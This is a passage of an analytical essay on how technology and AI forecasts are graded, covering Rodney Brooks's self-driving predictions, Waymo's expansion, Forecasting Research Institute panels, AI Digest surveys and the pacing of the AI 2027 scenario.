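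Brooks based the dates on a rough rule about how much of a technology already exists. Something that nobody has shown in a laboratory is very far off, a prototype is still far off, and a product that needs only gradual changes to things already in mass production may come fairly soon. Brooks then allowed for slow adoption, citing IPv6, the internet's newer addressing system. Engineers defined it in 1996, and under Brooks's own rule it would have been universal by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried at most about a fifth of traffic. Growth can also be faster than the rule suggests. Brooks admits not foreseeing the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by 2018 and 582 times by 2026.

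Each January Brooks marks the predictions that have come due as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Grading a NET ("no earlier than") prediction is easier than it looks, because it fails only if the event comes early and succeeds even if the event comes ten years late or never happens. Only one of the eighteen predictions in the self-driving table, which also covers electric and flying cars, has a BY date. Brooks predicted that some major city would ban parking and human-driven cars from a sizeable area by 2031, and now considers that prediction to be in grave danger of failing.

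Brooks's success rate is therefore better evidence of whether his predictions were too pessimistic than of whether they were too optimistic. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share was below 8.5% in 2025, so the prediction is safe, but anyone who had read 2027 as an estimate of the date would have been badly misled. The "no earlier than" form was a fair test against the executives of 2017, because they had named years that Brooks ruled out.

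Even a written prediction can differ between versions, so the record needs a fixed copy. One version of the 2018 table predicts the first driverless taxi service in a major American city no earlier than (NET) 2022, while later scorecards give NET 2021. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, which would contradict either prediction if those suburbs count as a major city.

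In the latest scorecard, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from July 2026, Brooks (2026) graded seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 before they were due. Nineteen remain open, including five labeled NIML ("not in my lifetime").

### Fifty cities before 2028

One of the seven predictions was that driverless taxis would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028. It fails if they do so by the end of 2027. Waymo operated in three cities at the start of 2025 and five at the end. In July, Brooks declared the prediction correct because he expected Waymo to double to ten cities in 2026 and could not see it growing fivefold the year after.

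Waymo has since grown faster than that. It had 14 cities by early September, after it began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By late October it had 15, with another 15 listed as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It grew from 5 cities to 15 in ten months, doubling every six months or a little more. At that rate, it would reach 50 cities in September 2027, in time to prove Brooks wrong. At its average rate since the start of 2025, it would get there in about March 2028. Brooks will probably still be right, because Waymo would have only 30 cities even after adding all those listed as "up next". But the July reasoning assumed that Waymo would need to grow fivefold in 2027, and it now needs to grow a little more than threefold.

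The count also depends on how cities and starting dates are defined. Waymo serves San Jose, one of the hundred biggest cities, as part of the San Francisco area, so a count by municipality would be higher. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), service in San Diego and Tampa opened gradually from September to people who had signed up, and to everyone only on 14 October. Either September or October could therefore be treated as the start.

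Brooks made the prediction easier to refute in one respect. The 2018 wording said "driverless", by which Brooks meant cars with no human help at all, but the July grading accepts cars that remote staff can assist. The word "such" in the original still favours Brooks, because it refers to services like the one in the line above, which uses cars that people also drive at other times. Waymo's service does not work that way, so on a literal reading it could open in all hundred cities without refuting the prediction.

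### What counts as driverless

The verdict on another prediction depended on its wording. Brooks had predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service "with arbitrary pick and drop off locations" before 2032. In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo already had something that looked and felt like this in San Francisco, eight years early, but did not accept it as a miss. Brooks instead introduced a fourth verdict, "hemming and hawing", for something that appears to have happened but is not what companies had promised, because undisclosed humans are helping.

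The commenter in calvinfo's thread calls this "heavy handed rules lawyering" and cites the takeover figures as proof that the cars drive themselves. Brooks cites reports of remote help every one to two miles. These numbers differ by a factor of thousands because they count different things, and California's regulator now publishes a figure that falls between them.

| What the figure counts | Miles between events |
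|---|---|
| A safety driver takes over a Waymo test car (California, 2024; calvinfo's thread) | about 10,000 |
| A Waymo taxi stops and remote staff help it (California, third quarter of 2026; Hubbard) | about 200 |
| Remote staff send the car any instruction (reports up to January 2025; Brooks) | 1 to 2 |

The middle figure, which amounts to about four stops per hundred rides, is the most relevant to passengers. It suggests that most rides need no help that a passenger would notice. It does not refute Brooks's figure, because it may leave out advice that remote staff give while a car is moving.

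Brooks's position is also hard to reconcile with the July grading. If a remotely assisted taxi counts as driverless in the prediction about fifty cities, it should count here too, and then the 2032 prediction was wrong by eight years. Brooks has two better defences. The first rests on the word "arbitrary", because Waymo's cars still choose their own stopping places. In August 2026 one would not take Brooks home, even after more than twenty minutes on the line with customer support. The second is that Brooks said in the 2018 post that the milestones referred to "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations. Brooks set that condition before anyone knew the result, so it deserves more weight than a distinction drawn in 2025.

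Waymo does not yet clearly meet it. Hong reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, although the division also includes other businesses. In California, 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove that quarter were without a passenger.

### Wrong or late

The promises were wrong on their own terms. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without having launched the service it had promised for 2021. GM suspended Cruise's operations in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a person whom another car had just hit, and shut Cruise down a year later. Many people in 2017 also expected a car that a family could own and send anywhere. The self-driving cars that exist instead are taxis that operate in limited areas, with help from remote staff and from gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing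 a door that a passenger left open.

The case for calling these promises late is that people in fifteen American cities can now hail the kind of taxi that GM promised for 2019, although a competitor, Waymo, runs it. Waymo's rides more than tripled in 2025, to 15 million, and in February 2026 it provided over 400,000 a week. Anyone who had judged the promises early would have missed this. For example, in January 2024, after the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated".

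Growth since then, which is the best guide to whether the service is still catching up, has been uneven. Waymo's Californian rides reached about 357,000 a week in September 2026. Hubbard calculates that this is 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the peak in April. Growth probably slowed partly because Waymo kept its cars off freeways from May to the end of July after several safety incidents.

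"Late" therefore fits the narrow claim that a company could run driverless taxis in a big city, which came true about five years after GM's date. It fits Tesla's promises much less well. By Brooks's count, Musk had predicted unsupervised self-driving for the following year eleven years in a row, so the predicted date stayed a year away.

Waymo, the American leader in robotaxis, had roughly 1,800 cars in August 2025, according to an estimate that Brooks cites. By September 2026 it had more than 3,600, according to Bloomberg estimates cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). If the fleet kept doubling at that pace, it would reach a million in about 2035, fifteen years after the date Musk gave for a million robotaxis in a forecast made one year ahead.

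## Expert panels: whether early accuracy identifies the better long-range forecaster

Brooks was right about the executives' dates for self-driving cars, but one person's record cannot show whether people who are accurate early are also more accurate about later dates. A proper test needs many people to answer the same short-range and long-range questions, with the short-range answers scored once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, began such a test in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest in forecasting threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

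### The 2022 tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) and 89 were experts. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then joined mixed groups and forecast again. The institute rewarded accuracy and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It counted 172 questions, while *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives 59, presumably because many questions covered several dates.

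By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models (MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY for understanding long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

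| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Each figure in the last column is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts. The four ratios multiply to about 65, but all four results come from the same surge in language models, so the combined evidence is probably closer in strength to a single ratio.

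Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology, so the overall ranking depended heavily on the mix of questions.

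Across all the resolved questions, experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

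Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts beat a typical individual by about one standard deviation but did not beat trend extrapolation. Someone deciding whom to follow in 2026 would therefore do better with the median of a good panel than with a typical member, but would still have reason to compare that median with a plain trend line.

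### What a zero correlation can show

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was significant. The most accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the others.

This finding shows only that an onlooker could not use the accuracy scores to choose between the worried camp and the unworried one. It does not show that good short-range forecasters lose their advantage over long periods, because nobody yet knows whose estimates for 2100 are right.

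Thirty-eight questions are also too few to rank individuals reliably. Suppose each event has a 20% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 20%, which is correct, and another always says 10%. With squared-error scoring, the second forecaster loses 0.17 points to the first whenever an event happens and gains 0.03 whenever one does not. Over 38 questions, the second forecaster comes out ahead if no more than five events happen, which has a 20% chance. If the questions overlap so much that they are equivalent to only ten independent ones, the second forecaster's chance of coming out ahead rises to 38%.

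Noise of this kind also weakens any correlation between accuracy and other beliefs. The standard correction is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}},$$

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill rather than luck. With 169 people, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with values up to about 0.15. If a quarter of the variation reflects skill, the true correlation could be as high as 0.30, and if only a tenth does, it could be nearly 0.5. These shares are guesses, but low ones are plausible. The institute had selected everyone in the tournament for skill or knowledge, so there was little difference in skill left to measure. A very strong relationship would probably have appeared anyway. A moderate one could easily have escaped notice.

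More questions will resolve in 2030, but some will probably do little to show which group forecasts better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but both groups expect a no, which would favour the superforecasters only slightly (a likelihood ratio of 0.92, experts to superforecasters).

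### A panel that answers every month

The institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), should produce resolved questions faster. It launched in June 2025, and panel members receive five or six questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts in the first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year.

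For most quantities, panellists give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. This lets the institute separate each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people, which contribute about equally to the total spread. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, but a quarter of the experts put their central estimate at 9% or lower and a quarter at 30% or higher.

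People who accept such an invitation differ from those who decline. Among the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, and the results hardly changed. But reweighting cannot show whether the few laboratory employees who took part think like those who did not.

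Some of the questions are about the panel itself. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked panellists to forecast what share of the panel would pick each scenario at the end of that year. In the rapid scenario, AI systems compress years of research into days, weeks or months and outperform every freelance software engineer. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, but strictly the figure is a forecast of the share of the panel that would pick it. An expert who feels sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 25%. The forecasters may also judge the outcome, and their earlier views could influence the verdict.

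### What a revision is evidence of

In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the panel's first round about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The answers use forecaster Nate Silver's roughly logarithmic scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap between them. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

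Surveying the same people each time at least rules out the possibility that the forecast changed because the later survey reached different people. That could have happened in separate surveys of AI researchers, where the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the respondents had learned from new evidence or had merely kept the event 15 to 25 years away, as forecasters have long tended to do.

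The movement in LEAP was modest, however. About 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. If those percentages refer to the 264, about 40 people moved up by that much and 29 moved down. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a fifth of the time. Experts' average probability for level 9 or above rose from 32% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, although the two groups of experts were not exactly the same.

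A revision mainly reflects how the news compared with what people had expected. Someone who knows in 2025 that they will raise their estimate in 2026 should raise it immediately, so the direction of revisions should be unpredictable for a forecaster who uses evidence well. One upward revision suggests that progress beat expectations, but a long run of them would suggest that the panel keeps reacting too little, as the International Energy Agency did in its yearly solar outlooks.

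The panel's forecasts of AI capabilities show signs of that pattern. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% for 2026 on the hard problems of a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a note beneath the post, the set had only 15 problems and the best models had previously solved one each, so the jump amounts to four more problems. In a survey that opened in April 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

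Treating the panel's revision as further evidence alongside these results would be double counting, because the results are probably among the reasons panellists revised. No one will be able to score the revision either. Murphy and colleagues say the impact question will never resolve, because it is inherently subjective.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the same panellists have since answered questions about catastrophic risk. Once enough of the panel's short-range questions resolve, the institute could use far more than 38 answers to test again whether more accurate panellists tend to hold a particular view of the risks.

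### A proof that arrived before the forecast could come true

One of the panel's 2025 forecasts already shows how much a score can depend on resolution criteria. The experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Their median probabilities in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said at least 50% and another quarter said 10% or less.

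About a year later, an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where a smooth flow breaks down, in finite time. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Clay institute poses the problem in four versions, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the system proved the two that amount to a disproof. The work took about 88 hours and used up to 10,000 AI agents.

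Even so, the answer for 2027 will be no. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so, as the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. A proof from September 2026 cannot meet them before September 2028. It can still count for 2030 if a qualifying outlet publishes it by the end of 2028 and the Clay institute then acts promptly. For the only problem solved earlier, the Poincaré conjecture, the institute announced the prize seven years after publication. The same delay here would put the announcement in 2033 at the earliest.

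Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Anyone who applied the rule strictly in September 2025 should have given 2027 a probability close to zero, since a qualifying proof would have had to appear within about three months. The median answer of 10% suggests that many experts were thinking about the mathematics rather than the rules. Their 10% will have a squared error of 0.01 under the written criteria, which is an excellent score, but the error would be 0.81 if the forecast were scored against the event they were probably thinking of.

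The panellists' reasons are more informative than their scores. Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Mayland called this statement the biggest influence on the forecast. Other panellists dismissed such corporate claims, and one quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. About twenty months after Hassabis spoke, a rival company produced a solution to the problem that DeepMind reportedly had in mind.

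A dispute about credit matters less for this question than for others. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. Both teams relied heavily on AI, so "substantially assist" probably applies whichever account is right.

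But Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has stricter wording about AI's role, so a dispute over how independent the system was could affect the verdict. Its 14 forecasters gave a median date of December 2033. The question requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal but no two-year wait, so the same proof could settle it years before it settles the LEAP question.

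### One-year forecasts by people who expected fast progress

Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected much more of AI than the LEAP panel did. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 forecasters through social media and its newsletter to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

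| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
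| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts on the five tests were good, with the worst miss on Cybench, but some of the starting values make the forecasts look better than they were. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to nearly 72%. The organisers added those figures several weeks after opening the survey, so on FrontierMath some people were forecasting a rise from 2% to 40% and others a rise from 24% to 40%.

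Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, partly because the survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 as its starting value. By the end of that year, combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. From the correct starting value, that growth would have given $21.8 billion and removed about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8 in a year. By contrast, the forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting more than three times the actual level.

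The forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance to an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three increases happened. Nobody could score a fourth forecast, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, which is a risk with any forecast that depends on a company's own ratings.

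Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them by then, but the difference was not significant. This resembles the tournament's finding, and Epoch AI offers an explanation other than noise. People with long timelines may agree that test scores will rise quickly but doubt that the scores are good evidence of how well machines can replace human workers. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades partly on those grounds. More tests of the same kind would not settle whether high scores mean that machines can replace workers.

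### Finding a question that would change minds

A near-term question is more useful if its answer would change people's minds about the long-range claim. The institute's *conditional trees* help find such questions. The long-range claim is at the end of the tree, and each earlier branching point is an event that would make the claim more or less likely.

McCaslin and colleagues built their trees from hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, named events at successive dates that would change it, and estimated the size of each change. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with written resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what probability they would give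 extinction if it did or did not happen.

Those answers are enough to calculate the value of information with the earlier entropy formula. McCaslin and colleagues report it as a percentage of the maximum, which is the share of someone's current uncertainty that the answer should remove on average. For a current belief $p$, this share is the expected drop in entropy divided by $H(p)$.

Suppose a tree has two branches, one where AI causes a serious accident by 2030 and one where it doesn't, and two people disagree about how likely a later catastrophe is. The worried person puts the catastrophe at 20% now, would raise that to 40% after an accident, and gives the accident a 30% chance. If there is no accident, this person's estimate must fall to $(0.20 - 0.30 \times 0.40)/0.70$, or 11.4%, because the two branches, weighted by their probabilities, must average to 20%. The sceptic's numbers work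 the same way.

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, belief now | 20% | 1% |
| Accident by 2030 | 30% | 10% |
| Catastrophe, belief after an accident | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe, belief after no accident | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Share of uncertainty the answer removes | 9.9% | 9.3% |

Both people should find this question well worth watching, but it may not bring them closer together. They start 19 percentage points apart. If there is no accident, the gap shrinks to about 11 points. If there is one, both become more worried and the gap grows to 35. Assuming a 20% chance of an accident, halfway between their two estimates, the expected gap is just under 16 points, about a sixth smaller than at the start.

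The real questions removed less uncertainty than the invented one. Among those that resolve by 2030, the best scored 3.55% of the maximum. It was about AI systems seriously restricting a country's people, for example by preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A question about revenue from deep learning scored 1.68%. The highest score overall, 6.34%, went to a question that runs to 2050, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and a poor response to them.

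Popular questions did worse still. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their own questions with the ten that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. A well-known bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test, which many people treat as a milestone, scored 0.27%.

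The ratings are rough because they came from eight people who spent no more than a minute on each question. The raters were also guessing how their own minds would change, which people may do badly, and nobody can check these guesses until the questions resolve. There was some evidence that the choice of rater matters, since superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about advanced capabilities and whether developers had made AI systems safe.

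*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, describes the institute's adversarial collaboration between people worried about AI and sceptics. The 22 participants looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would most change their beliefs about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put that chance at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much towards the other during the project. They expected the answer to one of their best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point.

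That figure suggests that events by 2030 are unlikely to settle the argument about 2100. Most of what the two sides disagree about lies decades after 2030. A claim about 2028 to 2033 is much closer to any check in 2027, so the best early questions about it could be considerably more informative.

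## AI 2027 and Situational Awareness: two scenarios graded part-way

Panel members answer separate questions, and a wrong answer about mathematics need not affect an answer about revenue. Someone who writes a scenario commits to a sequence of dated events, so readers can check the early ones while the later ones are still years away.

Two AI scenarios have received detailed checks of this kind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Ten months later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a similar future in much more detail. Kokotajlo's team grades its scenario by estimating how fast real events are progressing compared with its timeline. The most explicit scorecard for Aschenbrenner's essay uses verdicts such as "on track" and "wrong".

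### A scenario written to be checked

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. Around the start of 2027, OpenBrain's AIs take over its programming and then speed up research on their own successors. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the company slows down. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, and they attached figures to many of the steps.

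According to a note added to AI 2027 in November 2025, 2027 was the single most likely year when the scenario was published, and the median forecasts behind it were somewhat later. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its peak comes before its median. A moderate delay past 2027 is therefore roughly what the forecasts implied, and it is weak evidence against them as a whole.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, checks the scenario in four steps. It writes a detailed trajectory, waits, sees whether events are roughly following it, and, if they are, estimates their speed and adjusts the forecast. The third step matters because an estimate of speed along the trajectory means little if events have departed from it.

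In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. For example, consumer agents had struggled to find users, while coding agents had spread quickly. Some predictions were easy, and the group admits that one passage about how companies train models was already true at publication. The scenario was wrong about the race between companies, placing rivals three to nine months behind the leader when they were actually at most about two months behind. It also had China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, which had apparently not happened by August.

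### From an indicator to a pace

The *pace multiplier* is the actual speed of progress divided by the speed in the scenario. Suppose the scenario starts at $t_0$, an indicator really reaches some value at date $t$, and the scenario had it reach the same value at date $s$. Then

$$m = \frac{s - t_0}{t - t_0}.$$

OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June, about two and a half months after the start. OpenAI reached that value in October, after a little over six months, which gives a multiplier of about 0.4. Because these periods are so short, the multiplier ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 depending on which days in June and October one uses.

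Grading test scores requires an extra assumption about how the score moves from its starting value to the target. If it rises steadily in the scenario, the multiplier at the target date is the share of the predicted gain that models have achieved. Kokotajlo's team predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, the software-fixing test, by mid-2025. The February grading used a starting score of 72% and a best actual score of 74.5%. Models therefore achieved 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, a multiplier of 0.19.

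But the July 2025 forum post *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* used a starting score of 65%, which would raise the multiplier to 0.48. A commenter on the post preferred Anthropic's results with several attempts run in parallel. Those had risen from 70.3% to 80.2%, which would give a multiplier of 0.67. All three calculations use the same test and target and cover nearly the same period.

The July post concluded that the early milestones might take twice as long as predicted. It stretched the whole timeline by the same factor, which put self-improving AI in 2029. A co-author of the scenario replied that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August, so the predictions had six weeks left. That autumn, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the August predictions had essentially come true by the end of September. Five months of the scenario had therefore taken six months, which is 0.83 times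 the predicted pace. The paper's verdict was generous, since the best SWE-bench score was only 80.9% at the end of the year.

Estimates made about ten weeks apart ranged from 0.5 to 0.83. A one-month slip affects the estimate less as time passes, lowering the estimated pace by 17% after five months but only 5% after twenty.

### 65% in February, 75% in August

In the February grading, which used evidence up to the end of 2025, progress was about 65% of the predicted pace overall, but it varied widely by category.

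| Category | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Time horizon (length of coding task completed 80% of the time) | A rising curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18bn | About $20bn |
| Leading company's valuation | $500bn in June 2025 | $500bn in October 2025 |
| Compute | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run larger than GPT-4.5's |
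| Uplift to AI software research | Growth from an assumed level in early 2025 | By the end of 2025, about the level assumed for the start |

The group combined the results by averaging within each category and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 single predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute. Suppose those seven ran at full pace and the other eight, two in each of four further categories, ran at half pace. Averaging over predictions would then give 73%, and averaging over the five categories would give 60%, close to the actual results. The group preferred categories because most of its uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute can achieve. That choice is reasonable, but a reader who sees only "65%" cannot tell that another defensible choice would have given 84%.

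The time horizon has two figures because of a drawing error in a graph the team published in April 2025, whose curve did not match the team's own model. Real progress was 0.66 times the pace of the published curve and 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model. The corrected curve is the better test of what the team believed, but a strict grader would use the published one. If time horizon is one of five equally weighted categories, switching curves changes the overall average by almost 0.08.

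The forecast for this indicator is even more ambiguous at the next checkpoint, the end of 2026. The old model implies a time horizon of about three working weeks, while a trajectory that the team built by hand in its newer model implies about one working year (2,000 hours), which is roughly seventeen times as long. A measured time horizon of two months would be well ahead of the old model's figure and far behind the newer one's.

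Uplift scored badly mainly because the team later lowered its estimate for early 2025. It had written the scenario before a trial by the evaluation group METR showed AI tools slowing experienced programmers down. The team's estimate for the end of 2025 was close to its original starting value, so measured from that value, uplift had made almost no progress in nine months, even though the team thinks it grew substantially during 2025. The AI Futures Project said this "arguably" made the grade too harsh.

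In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) repeated the exercise in August. They put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method, and mostly worked with 75%. Uplift was again far behind the other measures of AI progress, for the same reason. The largest error was in public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey they chose. They wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. Public attention could also be left out of estimates of how fast the technology is moving, since it does not make models improve faster.

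Some of the rise from 65% to 75% may come from changes in the list of predictions. The August grading dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. Removing benchmarks, which had been slow, should raise the average, while removing compute, which had been mostly on pace, should lower it. Dropping expired predictions keeps a grading focused on recent progress, but it also hides old misses, much as each new solar outlook from the International Energy Agency left out the previous year's error. A second average over the original list would have shown how much of the rise came from changing the list.

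### Turning a pace into a date

If the scenario has a milestone at date $s$ and events continue at a constant pace $m$, the milestone should arrive at

$$t = t_0 + \frac{s - t_0}{m}.$$

The AI Futures Project counts from 2025.25, the beginning of April 2025, and places full coding automation 1.75 years later, at 2027.0. Dividing that interval by 0.75 gives 2.33 years, and adding this to the start date gives 2027.58, or about August 2027.

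| Pace | Full coding automation (start of 2027 in the scenario) | Superintelligence (end of 2027 in the scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The choice of milestone can move these dates by months. The team calls full coding automation the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An earlier version of the forecast used a slightly more demanding milestone, the "superhuman coder", which arrived in March 2027 on a central trajectory. At 75% of the forecast pace, it would arrive in about November 2027.

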